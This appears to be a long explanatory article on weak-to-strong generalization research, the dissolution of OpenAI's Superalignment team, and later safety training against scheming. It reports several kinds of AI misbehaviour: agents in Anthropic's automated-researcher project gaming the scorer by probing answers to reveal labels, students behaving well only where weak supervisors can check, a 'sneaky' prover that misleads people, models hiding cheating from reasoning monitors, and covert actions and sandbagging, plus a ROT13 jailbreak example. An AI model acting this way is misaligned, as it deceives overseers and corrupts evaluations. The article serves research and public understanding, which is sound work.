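The researchers also tried prompting the student instead of fine-tuning it. They put five examples with weak labels into its prompt and asked it to label the next. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest did at least as well as they had with naive fine-tuning. For those models, five imperfectly labelled examples were enough to identify many of the language tasks. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally still worked best. The researchers suspected that prompting works especially well on tasks that resemble the pretraining text, so it may be a poor guide to how a superhuman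 model would behave on unfamiliar tasks.

The other was the linear probe, which read the right answers more accurately after the student had trained on weak labels. This suggested first training the model on weak labels, to make the right answer easier to read from its activations, and then reading it with a simple classifier. But the probe itself was trained on correct labels. A usable version would have to work without them, and the paper doesn't provide one.

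Generative fine-tuning, which helped with reward modelling, is meant to increase salience directly by further training the model to predict ChatGPT conversations. Earlier work had found that a language model trained to predict online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive. Burns and colleagues hoped the model would similarly develop a clear representation of a reply's quality. They included every reply, even those that raters had ranked last, so the text did not show which replies people preferred.

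The extra training also improved models that later trained on correct labels. Measuring students against the old ceiling would therefore have exaggerated their progress, so the researchers gave the ceiling models the same extra training and measured the gain of 10 to 20 points against these higher ceilings. PGR also rose when the weak supervisors received the extra training, so the gain did not depend on students having training that their supervisors lacked.

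Combining generative fine-tuning with stopping at the true peak brought PGR on reward modelling to 30–40%, comparable with naive fine-tuning on the language and chess tasks. This again requires correct labels to decide when to stop.

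## Did the 2023 result hold up in later tests and theory?

Burns and colleagues released code for the experiment, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for further research. Outside groups soon reproduced the basic effect in openly available models, but the confidence loss, which had produced OpenAI's most striking results, helped much less in their tests. Theorists worked out conditions under which a student must beat its supervisor, and critics questioned whether the experiment tests the right thing.

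### Tests on open models

In 2024 EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. It trained them on 25 language datasets, nearly all from OpenAI's experiment. On four of these, every model scored almost perfectly, so the larger model had little room to improve on its supervisor. On the other 21, the larger model outperformed its supervisor.

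The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. Chance alone would produce a count that lopsided about once in 75 tries. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the confidence loss must have done worse by fairly large margins on the other five datasets. These results are consistent with OpenAI's, because EleutherAI estimated that its own pair of models fell in a range where the loss had made little difference for OpenAI too.

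EleutherAI also tried relabelling the training data with the student's own predictions and restarting training, dropping the 10% of labels that differed most from a probe's predictions, and training only on examples where the student's predictions were uncertain. None of these methods consistently beat ordinary weak-to-strong training, which EleutherAI suggested may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks.

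Other researchers have been more optimistic about better methods. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that learns to predict which questions it can answer and trains on its own answers to those questions. This student outperformed students that always used the weak labels. Shi et al. (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-Strong Generalization?*, improved both the labels and the choice of questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% in mathematics with some models.

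In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 12 pairs of models and 15 of OpenAI's tasks. The students had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were trained with the confidence loss. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5%, and the same students trained on correct labels 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 46%.

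The researchers also partly explained why the gains vary so much between tasks. Students gained more where their mistakes had initially differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models. This could be a problem for any plan in which AI systems supervise their successors, because among 130 language models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were more alike.

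### Why disagreement can be a gain

If a student disagrees with its supervisor, one of them is wrong, and it is not obvious why it should usually be the supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student's disagreement sets a minimum for its improvement. Their result covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Let D(f, g) be the average of (f(x) − g(x))², the squared difference between two sets of answers. Then:

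D(student, truth) ≤ D(supervisor, truth) − D(student, supervisor)

The last term is the misfit, the error that remains when the student has matched the supervisor's labels as closely as it can.

Suppose two molecules both have a true solubility of 3 on some scale, and the student represents them so similarly that it must give them the same number. The supervisor labels them 2 and 6. The student fits these labels best by answering 4 for both. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the misfit between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student's error is 1, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

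The proof treats each set of answers as a point, and all the sets of answers the student could give as a region. Training moves the student to the point in that region nearest the supervisor. The proof assumes that the truth lies inside the region, and that the region is convex, meaning that any blend of two points in it is also in it. The lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth must then meet at a right angle or wider. If the angle were sharper, the student could move slightly towards the truth and get closer to the supervisor as well, so it would not have been at the nearest point. It follows from Pythagoras's theorem that the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

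This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the student can express the truth. If the two molecules really have solubilities of 2 and 6, the supervisor is perfect, but the student still answers 4 and 4, so its disagreement is all error. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles in a simulation, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. Anyone can measure misfit without correct labels, but knowing whether it is a gain or a loss requires an independent reason to trust the student.

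A second version of the theorem covers students that can only approximate the truth and are trained on a limited number of labels, but it adds error terms. These terms can matter in practice. In a test on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, every student's error was higher than its supervisor's error minus the misfit. The subtraction was still useful for choosing between supervisors, because the supervisor with the lowest result had produced the best student.

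The 2024 theorem did not cover OpenAI's language experiments, because they used classification tasks and fine-tuned whole networks, for which the convexity assumption generally fails. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to classification with cross-entropy. It also relaxed the convexity assumption by blending the predictions of several student models, with an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption and related the expected gain to the expected misfit. Its analysis suggests that students do better when their predictions are more decisive, which gives the confidence loss some theoretical support.

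### How neighbouring examples correct wrong labels

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain the effect by the structure of the data. Suppose the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule gets "an incredible waste of two hours" wrong but the paraphrase "a horrible waste of two hours" right. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake on one review without making a new mistake on the other. If enough mislabelled reviews have correctly labelled paraphrases, the student fits the labels best by overriding the wrong ones.

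For reviews of one true type, such as negative ones, the bound is:

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αr/(1 − 2α)

Here d is how often the student disagrees with the labels, α is the share of labels that are wrong, and r is the share of reviews whose neighbours the student does not treat alike. The number c measures how well the correctly and incorrectly labelled reviews are connected. If c is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among more than 40% of the mislabelled ones. The proof requires this only of sufficiently large groups that the student could get right. When r is 0, the bound guarantees that the student is more accurate than its labels if d is below 1.5cα.

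Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, using the "incredible" and "horrible" rule as the supervisor. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model. The table gives the student's worst result from five training runs, and bounds from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

| True type of review | Rule's error (α) | Connection (c) | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
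|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The bound had implied an improvement only for the negative reviews. The student also did fairly well on reviews containing neither word, which the rule had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%. These results are good evidence for the explanation, but they come from one dataset, and the researchers needed correct labels to estimate c.

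The theory assumes that wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled ones nearby, which may not be true of human mistakes. If a confident tone fools a grader, it will probably fool them in every paraphrase that keeps the tone, so the student has no correctly labelled neighbour to learn from.

### What stops the student from copying

In both explanations, the student improves because it can't fit all of the supervisor's mistakes. A more capable student might be able to fit them. Much of the theory from 2025 and 2026 is therefore about what prevents this and for how long.

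Training time is one limit. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small neural networks and found that, with plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose this benefit if training continues. OpenAI's students also improved and then got worse. The number of labels is another limit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity as its teacher. When the student trains on a limited number of the teacher's labels, it lacks the room to reproduce the teacher exactly.

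Whether a student can improve on its teacher also depends on the kind of error the teacher makes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates the teacher's error into variance, which depends on the particular data it trained on, and bias, which is systematic. When variance dominates, the student's error can always be made to fall faster with more data than the teacher's. The student can reduce bias only under narrower conditions.

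The student's improvement over its teacher can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found a setting where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. They also found settings with no improvement. Their networks have a fixed random first layer and no pretraining, so the effect doesn't require pretrained knowledge, but the results can't be used to predict its size in a language model.

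### Good behaviour only where the supervisor can check

A student's average score doesn't show which cases it gets wrong. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a student might behave well on cases its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. They call this pattern weak-to-strong deception.

They had a weak model teach a stronger one to prefer harmless replies while a second training goal pulled against this. In one version, the second goal rewarded the student for preferring the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on human judgements of which replies were helpful. The researchers then collected the test cases that the student got right when trained on harmlessness alone but wrong once the second goal was added, and calculated:

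deception score = lost cases that the strong model knows and the weak model does not / all lost cases

A model counts as able to solve a case if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%. If the second goal spoils 100 answers and 30 of them are cases only the strong model can solve, the score is 0.3.

For reward models, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. Scores rose as the gap between the models widened. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the scores somewhat, but giving the student only the labels that were both correct and confident did not lower them.

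"Deception" is a strong word for this, because the student could behave this way without representing what its supervisor can check. When a supervisor is unsure, its label is near 50% and pushes the student only weakly towards the harmless reply, so the competing goal wins more easily. When the researchers removed the uncertain labels, nothing pushed the student towards harmlessness in those cases. The score grew faster than the number of cases only the strong model knew, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive. But weaker supervision in those cases could produce the same trend. The researchers also saw a similar pattern with no competing goal, and acknowledge that wrong labels might explain it.

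The result is worrying even if the model has no intent to deceive. Real assistants are trained on several goals at once, and a supervisor who checks only the cases they understand would miss many of the failures.

### Knowledge the student already has

Another objection is that the experiment measures how well weak labels draw out a model's knowledge, but alignment also requires the model to act on the right values. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* argues that earlier experiments differ in important ways from the goal of alignment, and runs the test on topics closer to that goal.

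Some methods draw out a model's knowledge without labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that several of them, which look for answers that fit well together, have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. On tasks where they do, the student evidently has little left to learn from a supervisor, weak or strong.

The model's knowledge of these tasks may also be unusually easy to draw out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels, or labels only from easier tasks, on datasets where truth was not the most prominent feature. One dataset contained public statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Another dataset mixed mathematics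 with political value judgements, and a good method should report less confidence on the value judgements. No method did reliably well on these harder tests. Weak-to-strong training, which the researchers did not test, also depends on the right concept being easy to find in the model.

Value judgements cause a further problem for PGR, because the strong ceiling requires correct labels and people don't agree on which labels are correct for disputed moral questions.

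OpenAI's researchers had replies to some of these objections. Burns and colleagues maintained that the setup captures some key difficulties of aligning superhuman models and that researchers could fix its flaws over time. Leike's view of GPT-4's moral knowledge implies that aligning a model's values is also partly a matter of drawing out what it knows. But a two-way classification test doesn't measure whether the model acts on that knowledge.

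There is also some evidence that supervisors pass on knowledge the student lacks. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got right and the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained instead on the weak supervisor's labels answered 42% of these questions correctly. Some of this is probably luck, since two training runs of the same model rarely make identical mistakes. The result also concerns facts and language skills, so it is weak evidence about values.

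### AI agents work on the problem

By 2026, weak-to-strong training had become a test of whether AI can do alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training. The project's human researchers included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on OpenAI's 2023 paper.

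The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the setting where OpenAI's students had done worst. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, over 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

One of their best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a direction that separates good replies from bad ones, without using correct labels. It gave more weight to weak labels that matched this direction. It then adjusted the student to be confident and to keep its preference when the two replies swapped places.

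The comparison with people is not quite even, because the researchers tuned old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

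Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the methods were tested on new tasks, the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The announcement calls the method the agents' "most effective", but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had a PGR of 0.78. So the trial doesn't show whether the best method would work at that scale.

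The method combined each weak label with the strong model's preference between the two replies to estimate which labels were correct. Sonnet's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for the preferences too simply, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first. The result fits the OpenAI team's suggestion that chat preferences are not salient to a base model.

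### What is established

Students often outperform weaker supervisors on tasks with known answers, and the evidence for this no longer comes only from OpenAI's models and data. Theory also gives good reasons to expect this result when the student can't easily fit the supervisor's mistakes. It remains unproven that any method makes the effect strong and reliable across tasks, or that the effect carries over to values and to models in production.

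Even with better training methods, checking how a model has generalized will remain a practical difficulty. Anthropic's agents improved their methods by watching PGR, a score that people supervising a superhuman model would not have. EleutherAI likewise concluded from its own uneven results that even if a model generalizes as its developers hope, they need a more reliable way to verify this than the human labels they started with.

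## What happened to the Superalignment team and its research in 2024?

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it with a four-year goal. Both of the team's leaders resigned that week. By the end of August, at least seven of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left the company, and four of those seven went on to work at its competitor Anthropic. Three more papers that originated in the team came out in June and July, but none continued the weak-to-strong experiments.

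### From the board crisis to the dissolution

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) recounts that the company's president quit in protest and that nearly all of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman soon returned as chief executive.

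The Superalignment team lost one of its two leaders in the crisis, although Sutskever did not formally leave for another six months. According to some reports, he was still leading the team remotely. But people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that he never returned to work and had no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving. The weak-to-strong paper, which names him as an author, came out three weeks later.

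Over the following months OpenAI let go two more of the paper's authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. On 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). Leike posted "I resigned" soon afterwards.

Leike gave his reasons for resigning that Friday. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Sutskever's exit finally led him to resign.

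On the same day, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would no longer keep the team separate and was integrating its members more deeply across the company's research. John Schulman, another cofounder, would become scientific lead for alignment. OpenAI said the integration had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn describes a more abrupt end, in which Leike resigned and OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had already started moving people, and it had moved Izmailov off the team before he left the company.

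Commentators disagreed about what the decision meant. AI companies that break up such teams argue that safety work does more good when it is spread throughout a company than when it is confined to a separate team. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) went further. It argued that Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to other well-paid work at OpenAI if their project had merely become obsolete, so they would have left only if the company had abandoned its commitment to safety.

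That argument fits Leike, who said much the same. It fits Sutskever less well, since he said he was confident in OpenAI. But a departing employee's praise was weak evidence at the time. Kahn reports that OpenAI made people who left sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused to sign or broke the agreements could lose their equity. Altman said he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

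### The dispute over computing power

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had pledged in July 2023. The team got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed each quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" computing power for projects that came up between reviews. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

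OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A few days earlier, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had answered Leike's public criticism, thanking him and writing that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". By Kahn's account, they also described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe.

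The wording of the pledge leaves unclear how much OpenAI had promised the team. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the team alone, and said it expected many teams to contribute. On a generous reading, work elsewhere in the company would count. The schedule over the four years was also unclear. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether the team would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

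A small allocation in the first ten months would violate the first of these schedules but not the last. Kahn's sources did not say what share the team received, so their account doesn't show whether OpenAI kept to the middle one. But a slow schedule doesn't explain why OpenAI repeatedly refused requests for more computing power, and dissolving the team ended any chance that it would receive the rest later.

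Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike publicly described a shortage of computing power. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, because Sutskever had been the team's only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another said the team had had the problem from the beginning. The sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage, but none disputed that there was one.

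One source said the shortage also held back the team's more ambitious research ideas, although the weak-to-strong paper shows the team could still run large experiments with models up to the size of GPT-4.

### What became of the twelve authors

Burns and colleagues describe their paper as a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team", a group within the Superalignment team. Seven of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by late August 2024, when Goldman (2024) published a list of recent departures in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

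- Ilya Sutskever left in May and cofounded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in June.
- Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May and started a team there whose subjects include weak-to-strong generalization.
- Collin Burns left by August and moved to Anthropic.
- Jan Hendrik Kirchner also left by August for Anthropic, where he worked with Leike on the automated weak-to-strong project.
- Pavel Izmailov worked on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models before he left, later contributed to Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and became an assistant professor at New York University in 2025.
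- Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting rapid progress towards superintelligence, in June 2024, and then founded an investment firm.
- Jeff Wu left by August, after helping to write one of the team's last papers.

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Burns to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses the security risks of new models, but replaced him with Chris Fall while he was still settling in (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

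Three of the other five authors certainly stayed at OpenAI, and they continued to work on safety:

- Leo Gao led a paper on sparse autoencoders, published in June 2024.
- Manas Joglekar helped to write *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer.
- Bowen Baker led *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), which found that penalizing a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide the thought and cheat anyway.

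Yining Chen helped lead a paper on prover-verifier games, published in July 2024. Goldman's list includes neither Chen nor the twelfth author, Adrien Ecoffet, but this doesn't prove they stayed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained. This is one former employee's count, and it includes people outside the Superalignment team. Schulman, whom OpenAI had named in May to lead its alignment research, was among those who had left by August. Kokotajlo also said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other groups at OpenAI where they could continue similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

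### The team's last papers

Leike was an author of all three papers that appeared in the two months after he resigned. Each belongs to a different part of the team's original plan.

The first came from interpretability. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many parts, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activity to see whether the method would work on a model that large. Larger autoencoders did better on most of the paper's measures of quality.

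The autoencoder still missed a great deal. When the researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The paper did not test how trained behaviour generalizes, but OpenAI researchers later used sparse autoencoders to investigate why a little bad training data can change a model's behaviour so broadly.

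The second paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (June 2024), was about scalable oversight. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted bugs into the code and described each one as if they had just found it, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers then trained CriticGPT with RLHF on people's comparisons of critiques.

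People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' critiques 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring mistakes. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the reviewers, but it sometimes reported bugs that weren't there. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

One of the paper's smaller results was that CriticGPT found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that human raters had marked as flawless. Most of these examples did not involve code, so the model had applied a skill learned from code reviews to other kinds of work. This kind of generalization is useful in a supervisor because nobody can write practice examples for every mistake a future model might make.

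Kirchner, Chen and colleagues came closest to the weak-to-strong experiment in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (July 2024). They asked how to train a model to write solutions that people can check. Training it only to get the right answer could make its reasoning harder to follow. The researchers therefore trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, on primary-school mathematics problems:

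1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions from both, and the cycle repeats.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. Only the small model had judged how convincing the solutions were during training, so the clarity the prover learned had generalized to people.

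People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same procedure therefore produced a model that was better at misleading people, and it too had learned by practising on a small model. The helpful prover, which was trained to be legible as well as correct, gained less accuracy than a model trained only for correct answers.

Like the weak-to-strong experiment, this one used a small model in place of a human supervisor. But the researchers used the correct answer to every problem in training, so the prover never had to improve on mistaken labels. Their method might help people supervise stronger models, but it does not address what those models will do when the supervision is wrong.

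### The Fast Grants

OpenAI also funded outside research on the problem through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme it announced in December 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Weak-to-strong generalization came first on the list of topics, ahead of interpretability and scalable oversight.

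In his talk that month, Burns promised more than $2 million in prizes for the following year's best work building on the weak-to-strong generalization paper. OpenAI then cancelled the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants, which funded proposals on many subjects rather than finished work on weak-to-strong generalization.

The programme funded 50 of about 2,700 applicants, according to *Research Highlight*, an article from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC). In April 2024, Zhiyuan Li of TTIC and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton received a grant to develop a theory of weak-to-strong generalization and design better training methods.

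Li and Arora later helped write *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025). It proved that a student can outperform its teacher even in the simple kind of network Oliveira and Paquette studied, and that stopping the student's training early makes this possible.

OpenAI also gave $133,000 to Chien-Ju Ho, of Washington University in St. Louis, for a project with human supervisors instead of small models. Ballard, in *Can weak human supervision train superhuman models?*, does not say whether this money came from the Fast Grants. Ho planned to train chess models on the games of players of different strengths. Early results suggested that when data is scarce, weaker players' games are better training data than strong players' games. Ballard suggests this may be because weaker players' games cover a wider variety of positions. If so, this benefit would differ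 from the one OpenAI had studied, in which a student model overcomes its supervisor's errors by drawing on what it has already learned.

### No direct sequel from OpenAI

Two narrow searches of the preprint server arXiv found no second weak-to-strong paper from OpenAI. They could have missed a blog post or a paper that described similar work in other terms, so they do not show that OpenAI stopped working on the problem. In 2023, Burns and colleagues had called for experiments that more closely resembled people supervising superhuman models, and for better results on reward modelling. The conference version of their paper, from July 2024, revised the original study but left both tasks largely undone.

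The closest follow-up was an Anthropic project in which Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong training.

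## Does OpenAI's safety training work outside the cases it was trained on?

After the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI kept developing safety training for its own models, and between 2024 and 2026 it published results for four methods. Deliberative alignment teaches a model written safety rules and how to reason about them. Anti-scheming training uses the same approach against deception. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritize instructions according to who gave them, and confession training rewards a model for admitting misbehaviour.

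A test shows more about generalization the more it differs from the training data. OpenAI has good evidence that its safety training still works when familiar requests are reworded, and some evidence that it works in new domains and on new kinds of tasks. But in 2026, one of its models failed on tasks that required working alone for long periods, in ways OpenAI's evaluations had missed.

### Reasoning over written rules

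A model trained with RLHF has to infer its developers' rules from graded replies, without seeing the rules themselves, and it has to answer immediately. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces two common failures to these constraints: helping with disguised harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Deliberative alignment requires a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI used the method on its o-series models, including o1. The researchers start with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training, then train it in two stages.

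1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The researchers give the model a prompt along with the safety rules for that type of request. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then a reply. A reward model that can also read the rules filters out poor examples. The researchers then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining text, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
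2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers more prompts, and the same reward model scores its answers against the rules.

Neither stage requires people to write or label replies.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The user asks for advice on taking payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, goes through the relevant policy, and notes that the user is probably trying to get around it. It then refuses.

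The example suggests why reasoning might help safety training generalize. The encoded request looks nothing like an ordinary one, so a model that had only learned to recognize bad requests could easily miss it. Once o1 has decoded the text, it is dealing with a kind of request that its training covers.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, an outside study presented at ICML in 2025, supports this explanation. It found that models with ordinary refusal training gave much safer results on unfamiliar attacks when they could pick the best of several replies. The models therefore had the necessary knowledge but did not use it reliably, because refusal training had taught them superficial shortcuts. Training them to reason over safety guidelines worked significantly better. Burns and colleagues had similarly argued that weak labels have to draw out what a model already knows.

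OpenAI says that deliberative alignment generalizes strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, but its announcement gives no figures for other languages or encodings. The ROT13 request is a single example, and it would count as out-of-distribution only if the training data contained no encoded requests. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether that was the case.

Safety training may need separate work for other languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small project that gave similar reasoning-based training to a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters. Translating the prompts was not enough to make the model safe across languages. Safety also depended on whether the training included translated chains of thought. Results from a model that small may not apply to o1.

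On OpenAI's main tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) while still answering harmless requests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, points out that people had designed those jailbreaks against models without o1's safety training. Attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might work better.

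Zvi also objects that the tests cover only whether a model follows OpenAI's content policy. In his view, deliberative alignment helps a model with good aims avoid mistakes, but would only help a model with bad aims pursue them more carefully. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) likewise attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model.

### Training models not to scheme

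In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tried the method on a harder problem, reducing scheming. A scheming model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other goal. Current models do not scheme in a sustained way, so the researchers measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

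*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) sets out the principles that OpenAI taught o3 and o4-mini. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and another rules out exceptions for unfamiliar situations. The two training stages resembled those of deliberative alignment. During reinforcement learning, the researchers scored only the models' actions, to avoid teaching them to hide their real reasons.

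Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described the training tasks in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* They were simple and covered only one type of covert action. Each gave the model a job and a rule, and the model could not finish the job without breaking the rule. The original models often broke the rule and hid it, but the researchers wanted them to decline and report the problem. A model could get full marks on these tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

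The tests were much broader, consisting of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently and by different methods. They covered sabotage, misrepresenting facts, cheating on graded tasks, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction in each.

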